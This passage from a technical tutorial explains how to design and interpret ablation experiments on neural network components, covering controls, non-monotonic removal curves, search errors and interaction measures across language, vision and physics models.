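| ImageNet accuracy | Greedy selection | Gradient-based selection |
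|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 80.7% | 80.7% |
| After removing a third of the heads | 73.6% | 66.5% |
| After further training | 80.2% | 80.7% |

The greedy selection was better by 7 points before retraining. After up to 120,000 training steps, the gradient-based selection was slightly better and matched the intact model. On CIFAR-100, a smaller image collection, the two selections differed by 4.6 points before retraining and 0.1 afterwards.

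The heads removed by the gradient method were not redundant in the original network. Removing them lowered accuracy by 14 points, and it recovered only after the other parts of the network changed. Anyone reporting that a model lost a third of its heads "without loss" should therefore say whether it was retrained.

### Controls

The basic control is to remove the same number of components at random, but with few random orders, a ranking can easily beat them all by chance. If the number of removed components is chosen in advance, a ranking no better than random would still have a lower curve than all five random orders one time in six. With 20 random orders, as Li and colleagues used for the Kanizsa figures, this would happen one time in 21. Pinier and colleagues used only five, but their ranking by contribution to the answer did more damage than random removal in all 17 models. This is much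 stronger evidence than a result from one model, although many of the models are closely related.

The results in *Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025) show why the control matters. The study zeroed groups of about 5 to 10 heads in two language models trained to reason step by step. In the larger model, ablating the heads linked to reasoning raised the score on a 2024 maths competition from 40.0% to 53.3%. Ablating heads linked to the model's behaviour before reasoning training raised it by the same amount, and ablating heads linked to trivia questions raised it to 50.0%. All three groups might interfere with reasoning, or scores may vary this much by chance, because the competition has only 30 problems and the model's output was partly random. Ablating several random groups of the same size would have helped to distinguish these explanations. In the smaller model, ablating the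 reasoning heads lowered the score from 30.0% to 26.6%, a difference of one problem.

Random sets should also draw their heads from the same layers as the ranked set. Ranked heads are often concentrated in a few layers, while random heads come from all of them, so a difference in damage may reflect location. Pinier and colleagues' five random orders didn't control for this, but their separate test in Llama-3.1-70B did. Ablating the 130 heads that attended most typically to repeated symbols lowered accuracy by 5.5 points, while ablating 130 heads from the same or nearby layers that attend to the odd symbol out lowered it by 15 points. In the cumulative curves, ablating the odd-symbol heads had done less damage than ablating the repeated-symbol heads. The reversal suggests that the earlier difference was partly due to which layers the heads were in.

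To build a layer-matched trajectory, the experimenter can replace each head in the ranked order with a random unused head from the same layer. But a layer can soon run out of unused heads. If the ranked set includes 8 of the 12 heads in a GPT-2 small layer, only 4 remain for the control. Pinier and colleagues had to take 103 of their 130 matched heads from nearby layers, up to five layers away.

They also matched random sets of heads to the repetition heads by damage instead of size, to test whether ablating the repetition heads disrupted the model's representation of the pattern more than an equally harmful ablation of random heads. Ablating about 25 random heads was enough to do comparable harm. The match was rough, since the random sets lowered the probability of the right answer more but lowered accuracy less.

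Ranking and testing should use different prompts. A head's measured effect is partly due to chance, and a ranking favours heads that scored well by chance on the prompts used. Testing on the same prompts repeats these chance effects and makes the ranking look better than it is. A greedy order is especially prone to this because it selects the most extreme of many noisy measurements at every step.

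A convincing design needs both new test images and random orders for comparison. Li and colleagues used the same 16 images to rank heads and to test them on the Kanizsa figures, and they limit their conclusion to those images. For a second task, completing a broken line, they ranked the heads on 24 images and tested them on 40 new ones. Ablating the top 32 heads raised the error from 0.056 to 0.081, almost as much as disrupting the line in the input did (0.082). They didn't ablate random heads for comparison in this test, so any 32 of the 128 heads might have had a similar effect.

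Finally, the experimenter should measure the score with every component ablated instead of assuming it. In Pinier and colleagues' multiple-choice task, the ablated model's accuracy fell to zero, below the 25% that guessing would give. They counted an answer as correct only if it was the model's top choice from its whole vocabulary, and a badly damaged model may produce a word that isn't among the options.

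In the IOI task, replacing every head's output with zeros or fixed mean values stops information about the names from reaching the end of the sentence. The model may still give "Mary" a higher logit than "John" in general. If every prompt also appears with the two names swapped, this bias cancels and the average logit difference is exactly zero.

The fully ablated score also provides a check on the code, since all orders that cover the same components must end at that score. Zhang and colleagues left the first and last layers out of their ablations, so the heads in those two layers remain at the end of their curves, and the final score isn't the fully ablated score for the whole network.

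## Reading a curve that turns back

Because every complete order of removal ends at the same fully ablated score, a curve that falls below that score on the way has to rise again before the end. This can look like recovery even when none of the original behaviour has returned. To tell the two apart, it helps to rescale the curve so that the fully ablated score, or floor, is 0 and the intact score is 1:

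rescaled score = (F(S) − F(all)) / (F(∅) − F(all))

Stöhr, Kniesel and Ropinski (2026) use this scale in *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction*, a study of models that answer questions about images. A rise from 0.2 to 0.6 means that part of the behaviour has come back, while a rise from −0.3 to 0 means only that the model no longer does worse than it would with every component off.

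The table lists the common shapes, their possible causes and a check for each cause.

| Shape | Possible cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Steady decline | The components contribute separately | Change the order. Each marginal effect should stay about the same |
| | Single prompts or orders turn back, and the average hides it | Plot them separately |
| Plateau, then a drop | The components removed along the plateau do little | Remove the component at the drop first. The drop should be as large as before |
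| | They were covering for one another | In the same test, the drop should be smaller |
| | The score can't register the loss | Use the logit difference instead of accuracy |
| Rise | The removed component opposed the answer | Freeze the other components' outputs and repeat the removal. The score should still rise |
| | The removed component acted through others, for example by feeding an opposing one | In the same test, the rise should disappear |
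| | The final normalisation stretched what was left | Record the size of the final sum at each step |
| Collapse, then recovery | The score fell below the floor and returned to it | Measure the floor |
| | The replacement values disrupted the model | Repeat with another replacement value |
| | Noise | Test the same two sets on new prompts |

### When ablating 26 heads does more damage than ablating 144

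The best-documented turn is in the IOI task. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ran GPT-2 small on 1,000 prompts and replaced head outputs, at every token position, with the outputs from a matched prompt about other people. Replacing the 26 heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but replacing all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The margins of error are about 0.15, and replacing all the heads lowered the logit difference less on 860 of the 1,000 prompts, so neither noise nor a few unusual prompts can explain the result.

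The losses are enough to calculate the rescaled score, which equals 1 − L(S)/L(all).

| Heads ablated | Loss in logit difference | Rescaled score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| The 118 outside the circuit | 1.44 | 0.61 |
| The 26 in the circuit | 4.75 | −0.29 |
| All 144 | 3.68 | 0 |

If the two groups acted separately, the loss from ablating both would be 4.75 + 1.44 = 6.19. The measured loss is 2.52 smaller (before rounding), and this difference is the interaction noted earlier. Once the circuit is off, ablating the other 118 heads therefore changes the loss by 1.44 − 2.52 = −1.08.

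The shape of the curve depends on which group is removed first. When the circuit is removed first, the rescaled score drops from 1 to −0.29, then rises to 0 as the other heads are removed. Removing the other heads first lowers the score at both steps, from 1 to 0.61 and then to 0. Once the circuit is off, removing the remaining 118 heads produces the same net rise of 1.08 in any order, although individual steps could go up or down.

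The floor also follows from how the experiment replaces heads. When all 144 head outputs come from the matched prompt, the last position has the same token and receives the same head outputs as in that prompt. The MLPs at that position then compute the same outputs, so the model predicts exactly what it would for the matched prompt. That prompt normally mentions neither Mary nor John, so the logit difference between the two names should average about zero. The intact score is then about 3.68, close to the 3.56 that Wang and colleagues measured, and the score without the circuit is about −1.07.

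With only the 118 outside heads working, the model favors "John", the wrong answer, typically by odds of nearly three to one. Removing those heads as well makes the odds even. The curve rises because the model stops favoring the wrong answer, but it never goes back to favoring the right one.

The two negative name movers, which usually work against the correct answer, can't be responsible for the wrong answer here because they belong to the circuit and were already off. Some of the heads outside the circuit may promote any name in the sentence, which would favor "John" because it occurs twice. Vaidyanathan and colleagues don't identify the heads involved. Ablating each of the 118 outside heads individually, with the circuit off, would take 118 evaluations and show which removals raise the score most, but it could miss heads that compensate for one another.

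Vaidyanathan and colleagues also cite a related observation by Shi and colleagues (2024), who cut individual connections between components in the IOI circuit instead of replacing whole heads. Cutting every connection in the model had less impact than cutting only those in the circuit. The effect therefore doesn't depend on ablating whole heads.

### An answer that inverts

Stöhr and colleagues found a similar turn after removing one or two heads. They asked three vision-language models, which take an image and a question, about the relative positions of two objects. To rank the heads, they ran a model on an image with the objects swapped, inserted one head's output from the original image, and measured how far this moved the answer back toward the original one. They then ablated heads from the top of this ranking, replacing each head's output with its average.

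The inverted curves come from Gemma3-4B, whose language part has 272 heads. Inserting the output of its top-ranked head alone fully restored the original answer. On some of the left-right image sets, ablating that head took the rescaled score below 0. The score was still negative with two heads ablated, returned to 0 by the fourth head, and stayed near 0 after that.

Stöhr and colleagues attribute this to heads that push towards the wrong answer, which nothing balances once the top head is ablated. They describe the later ablations as restoring parts of the original behaviour, but 0 is the score of the fully ablated model, which they note retains none of that behaviour.

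Their explanation fits the fall better than the rise. The ablation starts at the top of the ranking, so the third and fourth heads ablated were among the four that did most to restore the right answer. The heads that most strongly favoured the wrong answer are at the bottom of the ranking and had not yet been ablated. Either the third and fourth heads began to favour the wrong answer once the top head was ablated, or they supplied information that the opposing heads depended on.

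An experimenter could separate these explanations by freezing the outputs of all later components just before removing the third head. If the score still rises, the head itself was writing towards the wrong answer. If the rise disappears, the head was acting through the frozen components.

Opposing heads in the IOI circuit can depend on other heads in this way. Ablating negative name mover 10.7 in the intact model raises the logit difference by 1.25. If S-inhibition head 8.6 is already off, ablating 10.7 raises it by only 0.62, because ablating 8.6 has already removed half of the harm that 10.7 does. Ablating 8.6 also halves the effect of the other negative name mover, 11.10, from 0.83 to 0.41.

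Removing head 8.6 still lowers the logit difference by 1.21 overall, because the name movers use the same information. Removing a shared source raises the score only if it weakens the opposing components more than the helpful ones.

Accuracy can make an inversion look like a much larger recovery. With two possible answers, a model that prefers the wrong one might be right 20% of the time. If further ablation removes the preference, accuracy rises to about 50%, although the model now has no information about the image. The floor can differ from chance, as in Pinier and colleagues' four-option task, so the experimenter has to measure it on the same metric as the curve.

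### A rise above the intact score

A curve can also rise without falling first. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) studies how Qwen3-4B-Base learns arbitrary labels from examples in its prompt. The prompt might label compliments "foo" and complaints "bar", then end with a new sentence for the model to label. The score is the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other, which equals the logit difference when each label is one token.

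Gao and Gao identified 24 heads, which they call brakes, in layers 22 to 34. These heads lower the score of the label shown most recently in the prompt. Ablating all 24 on new prompts raised the average score by 1.39, from an intact value of about 0.68. Ablating 24 random heads from the same layers raised it by 0.22. All other heads were intact, so the rise from ablating the brakes doesn't depend on earlier ablations.

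The heads that look up the labels give more weight to recent examples, and the brakes offset that bias. Without the brakes, the model is biased towards whichever label came last, so its higher average score doesn't mean it is better at the task. An experimenter can detect this kind of change by plotting prompts whose last example has the correct label separately from those whose last example has the wrong one.

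Gao and Gao also kept 79 heads that they had identified as doing the task and ablated the remaining heads, only at the final position, in one band of layers at a time. The table gives the change in score for two kinds of invented label.

| Remaining heads ablated | Labels such as "foo" and "bar" | Labels such as "quil" and "zorp" |
|---|---|---|
| Layers 0–19 | −0.16 | −0.29 |
| Layers 20–27 | −0.07 | −0.10 |
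| Layers 28–35 | +0.09 | +0.17 |
| Sum of the three | −0.14 | −0.22 |
| All three bands together | −0.28 | −0.47 |

The cumulative curve may keep falling when the late band is ablated, even though the late heads act as brakes on balance. The last two rows show that ablating all the bands together lowers the score by about twice the sum of their separate effects. If the losses from the first two bands add up to 0.23, ablating the late band must then lower the score by another 0.05. Whether the late heads help or harm depends on what is already ablated, so the only way to know the shape of the curve is to measure it cumulatively.

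Gao and Gao later extended the set they kept to 189 heads. Ablating the other 963 (more than four fifths of the total) at the final position raised the score above its intact value, by 0.89 for the first kind of label and 1.26 for the second. Some of the ablated heads had been lowering the score, so the 963 were not redundant. A score above 1 on the rescaled curve shows that the ablation changed the behaviour.

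A smaller rise can come from arithmetic at the end of the network. Most transformers divide the final sum by a measure of its overall size before converting it into logits. Gao and Gao write the logit difference as:

logit difference = (sum of contributions to the difference) / (size of the final sum)

Suppose the contributions add up to 6 and the size is 3, which gives a logit difference of 2. Removing a component that favours neither answer leaves the 6 unchanged, but if it reduces the size to 2.5, the logit difference rises to 2.4. Changing the size can make the logit difference larger or smaller but can't change its sign, so if a curve crosses zero, the crossing must have some other cause.

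The raw logit of the correct answer is even less reliable. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, notes that removing components can inflate all the logits together, which may hide the damage to the correct one. In some models, the drop in the raw logit and the drop in its lead over the strongest competitor had opposite signs up to 45% of the time. Oskin recommends using the lead, partly arguing that a measure of damage must never improve as more components are removed. That holds when all the components support the answer, but removing the brakes really does increase the correct label's lead.

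### Plateaus and steady declines

Stöhr and colleagues' random orders show that the components removed along a plateau are not necessarily dispensable. The table compares the median number of heads, across their image sets, that they had to ablate in ranked and random order before the rescaled score fell below 0.1 and stayed there.

| Model | Heads in the language part | Ranked order | Random order |
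|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-4B | 272 | 1 | 91 |
| Ministral3-3B | 832 | 7 | 208 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 1,152 | 12 | 576 |

In random order, the score stayed near 1 for a long time before it dropped. Much of the drop probably comes from the combined loss of many heads outside the top few, each of which seemed harmless along the plateau. The idea that most heads are spare, and that the score drops when the random order reaches the few that matter, doesn't explain the drop well. A random set of 91 heads in Gemma includes the top-ranked head only one time in three, and a random quarter of Ministral's heads includes, on average, fewer than two of its top seven. The sizes are rough because each model had only three random orders.

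A plateau near the floor is even less informative. In Gemma's inverted curves, the score stays near 0 after the fourth removal, while the remaining 268 heads are switched off. The score can hardly fall any further, so the plateau does not show whether those heads contribute to the intact model. Results from the random orders suggest that many of them do.

A steady average decline can also mislead, because many of the individual curves may turn back. In a GPT-2-sized model that Oskin trained, the median damage never decreased as the removals grew. But for 28% of the predictions that an ablation could change, some larger removal restored the original prediction.

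A smooth decline also does not show that the components act separately. Oskin also compared the fall in the correct token's logit with the sum of what the removed components had been contributing. The curve still went down, but the actual fall was only 42% to 50% of that sum, because the remaining components changed their outputs.

### Turns caused by the replacement value or by noise

Gao and Gao's results show how far a poor replacement value can distort the floor. When they replaced head outputs with averages over ordinary text, the score for the second kind of label fell from 1.13 to −0.79 with their chosen heads kept, to −0.83 with a random set kept, and to −0.82 with none kept. The ordinary-text averages were 2.5 times as far from the heads' real outputs as averages over matching prompts were, and they disrupted the later layers so badly that it no longer mattered which heads were kept.

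Ablating every head at the final position left a score of about 0.19 when the replacement outputs were resampled from matching prompts. A curve that ends near zero with one replacement value could therefore end far below zero with another. The prompts' labels must also match. An early version of Gao and Gao's control mixed prompts with different label pairs, which moved some results by up to a full unit.

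This kind of disruption is most likely near the end of a trajectory, where few original outputs remain. Oskin tested that end by keeping only a small part of the network active at the position of the prediction, then enlarging that part. In Llama-3.2-1B, keeping 154, 282, 588 and 1,724 components preserved 12%, 12%, 0% and 38% of predictions, respectively. In three of the four models, keeping more components sometimes preserved fewer predictions.

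Oskin attributes this to activations far outside their normal range, since how far they stray depends on which subset of components remains. The Llama percentages are consistent with a sample of only eight predictions, so the dip to 0% could be a single prediction. The recurrence in other models is better evidence than this dip.

Noise is a particular problem on tasks that the intact model can't do. When Stöhr and colleagues asked Gemma whether one object was in front of or behind another, it was right about 50% of the time. Its intact score was therefore close to its floor, and the rescaled score divides by the gap between them. A random change of 0.2 moves the rescaled score by 0.05 if the gap is 4, but by 1 if the gap is 0.2. This made Gemma's curves for these questions erratic, and their turns have no useful interpretation.

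Before interpreting a turn, the experimenter should check that the intact model performs well above the floor. The experimenter should then ablate each of the two sets on either side of the turn, run the model on the same new sample of prompts both times, and calculate the difference in performance for each prompt. Comparing within prompts removes much of the variation that affects both sets equally. New prompts matter here, as in ranking, because the experimenter picked out the turn after seeing the curve.

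### The smallest removal that breaks the behaviour

Researchers often reduce a curve to one number, the smallest removal that breaks the behaviour. Oskin calculated this number separately for each prediction. Oskin ranked single MLP neurons and single channels (individual numbers in an attention head's output) by how much each contributed to the predicted token, then looked for the shortest list from the top of the ranking whose removal changes the prediction.

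Bisection is the quickest way to find the smallest removal that changes the prediction. The experimenter removes half of the ranked components and checks the prediction. If it has changed, the search continues among smaller removals, and otherwise among larger ones. A list of 1,000 components takes about 10 tests instead of up to 1,000. But bisection works only if, once a removal changes the prediction, every larger one does too, which is not the case when the curve turns back.

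Suppose turning off the top k components changes the prediction when k is 3, 6 to 9, or 12 to 16, but at no other size up to 16. Bisection tests 8 (changed), 4 (unchanged), 6 (changed) and 5 (unchanged), then reports 6. The smallest removal that changes the prediction is 3, and the prediction stays changed from 12 through 16. The reported 6 is neither of these thresholds and depends on which sizes the search tested.

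Oskin checked bisection against a test of every size.

| Model | Predictions that came back after a larger removal | Predictions where bisection missed the smallest size | Largest error, in components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oskin's GPT-2-sized model | 28% | 16% | 4 |
| The same design with a different activation function | 11% | 0% | 0 |
| GPT-2 | 16% | 6% | 16 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 17% | 10% | 25 |

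Each row covers only 25 to 37 predictions, so the differences between models are uncertain. Bisection reports only tested sizes at which the prediction changed, so any error is an overestimate. It was right often enough that the median over predictions could look correct while individual results were wrong.

The predictions come back because the components share inputs. Removing one may change what many lower-ranked components compute, so the next removal happens in a network that behaves differently. Oskin calculated the ranking in the intact model, so it no longer describes the changed network.

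Testing every size avoids the search error, but the experimenter still has to choose whether to report the first size that succeeds or the size from which all larger ones succeed too. Oskin reports the first size that succeeds. This is the right choice for showing that some small removal is enough to change a prediction, but it summarizes the whole curve poorly because each additional size tested makes it more likely that noise will push the score across the threshold.

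Stöhr and colleagues use a stricter rule. Their k10 is the smallest number of heads at which the rescaled score is below 0.1 and stays there at every larger size tested, so a brief dip doesn't count. They measured every size from 1 to 32 heads, then larger sizes at widening intervals.

The rule covers only the sizes on the grid. In the example with 16 components, a grid of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 would put the permanent change too early, at 8, because it skips the returns at 10 and 11. The rule can also put the change too late, because one noisy point above the threshold at a large size can raise k10. For Gemma's front-behind questions on photographs, where the model was guessing, k10 was 31 in the ranked order, compared with a median of 1 over all the image sets. In one of the three random orders for the same questions, k10 was 1, so ablating a single random head appeared to remove the behaviour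 permanently.

The rule also treats an inverted answer as a removed one, because any negative score is below 0.1. Gemma's k10 is 1 on the left-right image sets where ablating the top head reversed the model's preference. Requiring the score to stay between −0.1 and 0.1 would raise it to 3 or 4. In the three-component model, removing A, B and N in that order takes the rescaled score from 1 to 0.5, then −0.5, then 0. The one-sided rule is met after the second removal, when the model prefers the wrong answer, and the two-sided rule is met only after the third, when the model has no preference.

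A one-sided threshold is suitable for finding how many removals stop the model from favouring the right answer. A two-sided threshold is better for finding how many removals stop it from using the relevant information, since a model that reliably gives the wrong answer must still be using some of that information.

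## Comparing joint effects with single effects

A plateau in a trajectory can mean that the components removed along it do nothing, or that they cover for one another. The basic test is to ablate the whole group together and compare the loss with what the single effects add up to:

total interaction = joint effect − sum of single effects

The joint effect of ablating a group of components can be compared with the sum of their single effects by subtracting the sum from the joint effect. For two components, the difference is their interaction, and for a larger group it is the sum of all the interactions within the group. If every component contributes separately, the difference is zero.

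Measuring the total interaction in a group of 11 heads takes 13 evaluations: the intact model, 11 single ablations and the joint ablation. Every effect is a difference from the intact score, so an error in that score is multiplied by ten in the total interaction. Calculating the total interaction prompt by prompt keeps this error small.

Gong and colleagues compared the joint and single effects of ablating the name movers and backup name movers in GPT-2 small, replacing head outputs with zeros. With no heads ablated, the logit difference was 2.57.

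| Heads ablated | Loss in logit difference |
|---|---|
| The three name movers together | 0.28 |
| The three name movers and eight backups together | 1.30 |
| The same 11 heads one at a time, losses added up | 0.67 |

The single effects of the 11 heads add up to about a quarter of the logit difference, but ablating the heads together removes half of it, 1.9 times the sum. If the three name movers were ablated first, the logit difference would drop by 0.28, then by another 1.02 over the next eight heads.

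Most of the extra loss occurs because the backups have larger effects once the name movers are ablated. A backup's effect averages about 0.05 in the intact model and 0.10 without the name movers. Over eight backups, that increase accounts for about 0.45 of the total interaction of 0.63. Most of the remainder comes from interactions among the backups. Without the name movers, their separate effects add up to about 0.82, but ablating them together has an effect of 1.02, so they also compensate for one another.

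### What the sign means

Some papers use "redundancy" for a joint effect larger than the sum of the single effects, as in the IOI task, and others use it for a smaller one. If the output is 1 when the gate is satisfied and 0 otherwise, the OR gate introduced earlier is an example of the first case and the AND gate is an example of the second.

| | OR gate (either input is enough) | AND gate (both inputs are needed) |
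|---|---|---|
| Single effect of A | 0 | 1 |
| Single effect of B | 0 | 1 |
| Sum of single effects | 0 | 2 |
| Joint effect | 1 | 1 |
| Interaction | +1 | −1 |

Each component in the OR gate is redundant as long as the other is on, whereas the model needs both components in the AND gate. Once one component of the AND gate is ablated, ablating the other has no further effect because the output is already destroyed. Someone who takes a smaller joint effect as evidence of redundancy may therefore conclude that the model can do without components it needs.

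A chain behaves like an AND gate. If A's only role is to pass information to B, ablating B after A changes nothing. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found this pattern in the IOI task. The interaction was negative for all 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and an earlier head that supplies it, ranging from −0.004 to −0.503. The interaction was positive for backup head 10.2 and the group of name movers. Ablating 10.2 caused a drop of 0.05 in the intact model and 0.31 when the name movers were also ablated.

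Saturation also makes the joint effect smaller than the sum of the single effects. Suppose ablating either of two heads alone lowers accuracy from 90% to 30%, on a task where the fully ablated model scores 25%. The single effects add up to 120 percentage points, but ablating both heads can lower accuracy by only 65, whatever the relationship between them.

The gate interpretation assumes that both components support the answer. S-inhibition head 8.6 and negative name mover 10.7 form a chain, with 8.6 feeding 10.7, yet their interaction is about +0.63. It is positive because 10.7 does only half as much harm once 8.6 is off. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a positive interaction in all eight pairs of an S-inhibition head and a negative name mover. A positive interaction is evidence of backup only when the components support the answer, so the experimenter should check the signs of the single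 effects first.

### Smaller joint effects reported as redundancy

In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) ablated eight groups of three learned features in Geneformer, the gene-activity model. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to split the residual stream into interpretable parts. Each group contained one feature from each of layers 0, 5 and 11. In seven groups, the three features related to the same biological process.

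The experiment measured how far each ablation changed the features in layer 17, over 200 cells. For each of these target features, Kendiukhov calculated a ratio from the standardised changes d:

ratio = |d(ABC)| / (|d(A)| + |d(B)| + |d(C)|)

The ratio averaged 0.59 for groups of three, compared with 0.74 for pairs. The joint effect was smaller than the sum for 94% of 5,000 measured targets and larger for 0.14%. Kendiukhov concludes that each feature carries a redundant copy of the information and that redundancy increases with group size.

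Ablating the third feature after the other two added almost nothing, with medians between 0.006 and 0.184. This fits a chain of features better than a set of interchangeable copies. If the features were copies, ablating one should change little and ablating all three should change a lot, so the ratio should be above 1 and the last ablation should do the most damage. A chain is possible because a feature in layer 0 can influence those in layers 5 and 11. The one group that combined two different processes also counts against copies, since its ratio was 0.56, no closer to 1 than the ratios of the groups that shared a process.

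The ratio also leaves out the direction of each effect, so it can fall below 1 without any interaction. Suppose A raises a target by 1, B lowers it by 0.6, and the two act separately. Ablating both changes the target by 0.4, while the absolute effects add up to 1.6, so the ratio is 0.25. When components act separately, the ratio is never above 1, so its average falls below 1 whenever some of the effects have opposite signs.

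Saturation may lower it too. The autoencoder keeps only the 32 most active features at each position and sets the others to zero, so a target that has already dropped out of the top 32 can't fall any further.

The fall in the ratio from 0.74 to 0.59 also does not show that redundancy deepens. If the three single effects were equal and had the same sign, pair interactions of the observed size would alone bring the three-way ratio down to about 0.5. The measured ratio is higher, so on those assumptions the triple interaction partly offsets the pair interactions. Knowing the signed effects would settle this point. To test for a chain, the experimenter could ablate the layer 0 feature and record whether the other two features become less active.

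Rai and Ganguly (2026), in *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, also equate a joint effect smaller than the sum of the single effects with redundancy. They studied a 16-head transformer that classifies jets, the sprays of particles produced in a collider, by whether they came from a top quark. They set the outputs of heads to zero and measured the logit difference on top-quark jets. Joint and summed effects differed most for pairs of heads in the same layer. The single effects below are derived from the sums that Rai and Ganguly report.

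| Pair | Single effects | Sum | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.2 | 1.51 and 0.73 | 2.24 | 0.73 |
| 1.3 and 1.0 | 1.50 and 0.74 | 2.24 | 0.74 |
| 1.3 and 1.1 | 1.50 and 0.64 | 2.14 | 0.64 |
| 1.0 and 1.1 | 0.74 and 0.64 | 1.38 | 0.64 |

In the table, the loss is 1.51 with head 0.1 off and only 0.73 with both 0.1 and 0.2 off. This doesn't fit Rai and Ganguly's explanation, which is that the heads in these pairs produce similar outputs, so when one is off, the other partly compensates. If 0.2 compensated for 0.1, ablating it as well would raise the loss. A chain between the two heads can't explain the drop either, because heads in the same layer receive no input from one another.

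In all four pairs, the joint effect equals the single effect of the weaker head to within 0.001. A programming error could produce this pattern. If the code ablated the heads in order of importance, and switching off the second head in a layer switched the first one back on, each joint run would ablate only the weaker head. This is a guess, but anyone with the code could test it by checking whether both heads output zero during the joint run.

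The interactions look more ordinary for the 11 pairs from different layers, ranging from −0.44 to +0.02. The four most negative are between head 0.1 and a later head. Rai and Ganguly also measured how strongly each head influences the outputs of later ones, and head 0.1 had the strongest influence on these same four later heads. Their measurements therefore suggest that head 0.1 supplies information that the later heads use.

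### Interactions created by the measure

The choice of damage measure can produce an interaction between components that have none. KL divergence, a common choice, measures how far the ablated model's predictions are from the intact model's. It is zero when the two agree and can't be negative, so it has a flat minimum at the intact model. Gong and colleagues derive the consequence for small changes in the logits:

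KL ≈ ½ × (size of the change)²

Size here is weighted toward tokens with high probability under the intact model. Because KL grows with the square of this size, two changes that add up in the logits don't add up in KL. The table shows this for two independent shifts of size 1, in units where each alone produces a KL of 1.

| Directions of the two shifts | Sum of single costs | Joint cost |
|---|---|---|
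| The same | 2 | 4 |
| Unrelated (at right angles) | 2 | 2 |
| Opposite | 2 | 0 |

The first row looks like backup and the last row looks like a chain, although neither component affects the other. With n components, the ratio of the joint effect to the sum of the single effects can be anywhere from 0 to n even when the components don't interact in the logits.

This makes the results in *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) hard to interpret. The researchers studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy, in Google's Gemma-2-9B-it. They instructed the model to play a person who agrees to keep harmony, win approval or avoid conflict. They then zeroed attention heads and measured the damage as KL divergence. The table gives the ratio of the joint effect to the sum of the single effects.

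| Persona | Top six heads | Top ten heads |
|---|---|---|
| Seeks harmony | 0.18 | 0.96 |
| Seeks approval | 0.17 | 1.48 |
| Avoids conflict | 0.24 | 1.27 |

Jain and colleagues conclude that the six heads compensate for each other almost entirely when all are ablated together, but ablated heads can't compensate for anything. The low ratio could instead mean that the heads' effects on the predictions largely cancel, that the heads form a chain, or that other heads that are still on repair the damage.

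For the harmony-seeking persona, ablating ten heads instead of six multiplied the joint KL by 12, from 0.0057 to 0.0696, while the sum of single effects only about doubled. If the ten include the six, the four extra heads may have been compensating for the others, or the heads may all shift the predictions in the same direction. KL alone can't distinguish these explanations.

The pairs have the same problem. Jain and colleagues describe heads 22.10 and 22.11 as mutually substitutable backups. Ablating them separately gives KL values of 0.005 and 0.011, but ablating both gives 0.004, so the predictions end up closer to the intact model's than after either single ablation. If the heads were real backups for each other, ablating both should move the predictions further than ablating either one. The numbers would make sense if the two ablations shifted the predictions in roughly opposite directions.

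Jain and colleagues also call three pairs synergistic because their joint effects are 1.43 to 1.74 times the sums of their single effects. Two independent shifts can reach a ratio of 2, so these results don't demonstrate an interaction either.

Probability and accuracy can be misleading because they can make the joint effect of removing two heads look larger or smaller than the sum of their single effects. This can happen even when each head adds a fixed amount to the logit difference between two possible answers and nothing else responds to their removal.

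| Intact logit difference | Each head adds | Probability of the correct answer with both on, one off, both off | Sum of single losses | Joint loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 98%, 88%, 50% | 20 points | 48 points |
| 2 | 4 | 88%, 12%, 0.2% | 152 points | 88 points |

The heads act separately in both rows. The first joint loss is larger than the sum of the single losses because the intact model has spare margin, and the second is smaller because probability can't fall below zero.

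Experimenters who report KL or accuracy should therefore also report the logit difference. For sycophancy, this could be the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no" after a user asks the model to confirm a false claim. KL remains useful because it also reflects changes to answers outside the chosen pair. If no single pair of answers captures the behaviour, experimenters can add the logit changes from the single ablations for each token and compare the sums with the changes from the joint ablation. Gong and colleagues define interactions this way across all logits, so effects in opposite directions cancel before anyone measures their size. The final normalisation can still create small interactions in the logits.

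### Starting from the other end

All the single effects so far come from switching off one component in a working model. An experimenter can also start with a model that lacks the relevant information and restore one component. Both methods use a clean prompt and a corrupted prompt. In Vaidyanathan and colleagues' IOI experiments, the clean prompt is the usual sentence about Mary and John, and the corrupted prompt has three different names, each used once.

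- **Noising** runs the model on the clean prompt but gives one head the output it had on the corrupted prompt. The loss in score is the natural indirect effect (NIE), which is the single effect with a counterfactual replacement value.
- **Denoising** runs the model on the corrupted prompt but gives one head the output it had on the clean prompt. The gain in score is the pure indirect effect (PIE).

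Both test the same head, but the rest of the model has the right information in the first case and the wrong information in the second. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the gap between the two effects INT, for interaction:

NIE = PIE + INT

Suppose a head and the rest of the model form an OR gate. Noising the head leaves the output unchanged because the rest of the model is enough to produce it, so NIE is 0. Denoising the head restores the full output, so PIE is 1 and INT is −1. With an AND gate, noising the head destroys the output and denoising it restores nothing, so INT is +1. These signs are opposite to those in the earlier gate table because INT is calculated from gains in score, while the earlier interaction is calculated from losses. Backup therefore gives a negative INT but a positive interaction between ablations.

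The gap can be large, as it is for name mover 9.9. Restoring its output in the corrupted run raises the logit difference by 2.575, more than restoring any other head. Replacing its output in the clean run lowers the logit difference by only 0.294, the 12th-largest drop. INT is −2.281, so nearly all of what 9.9 can supply alone is unnecessary when the rest of the model has the clean prompt. Ranking heads by single effect would place one of the main heads for the task below several that don't write a name.

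Denoising, by contrast, underrates heads whose information is useful only if later heads can act on it. The duplicate token, induction and previous token heads are of this kind, with a PIE near zero and a positive INT. All nine rank among the top 26 heads under noising, but only one does under denoising. The two negative name movers also have a positive INT, with PIEs of −0.8 and −1.6. They do more harm when restored alone than in the clean run, where other heads partly counteract them.

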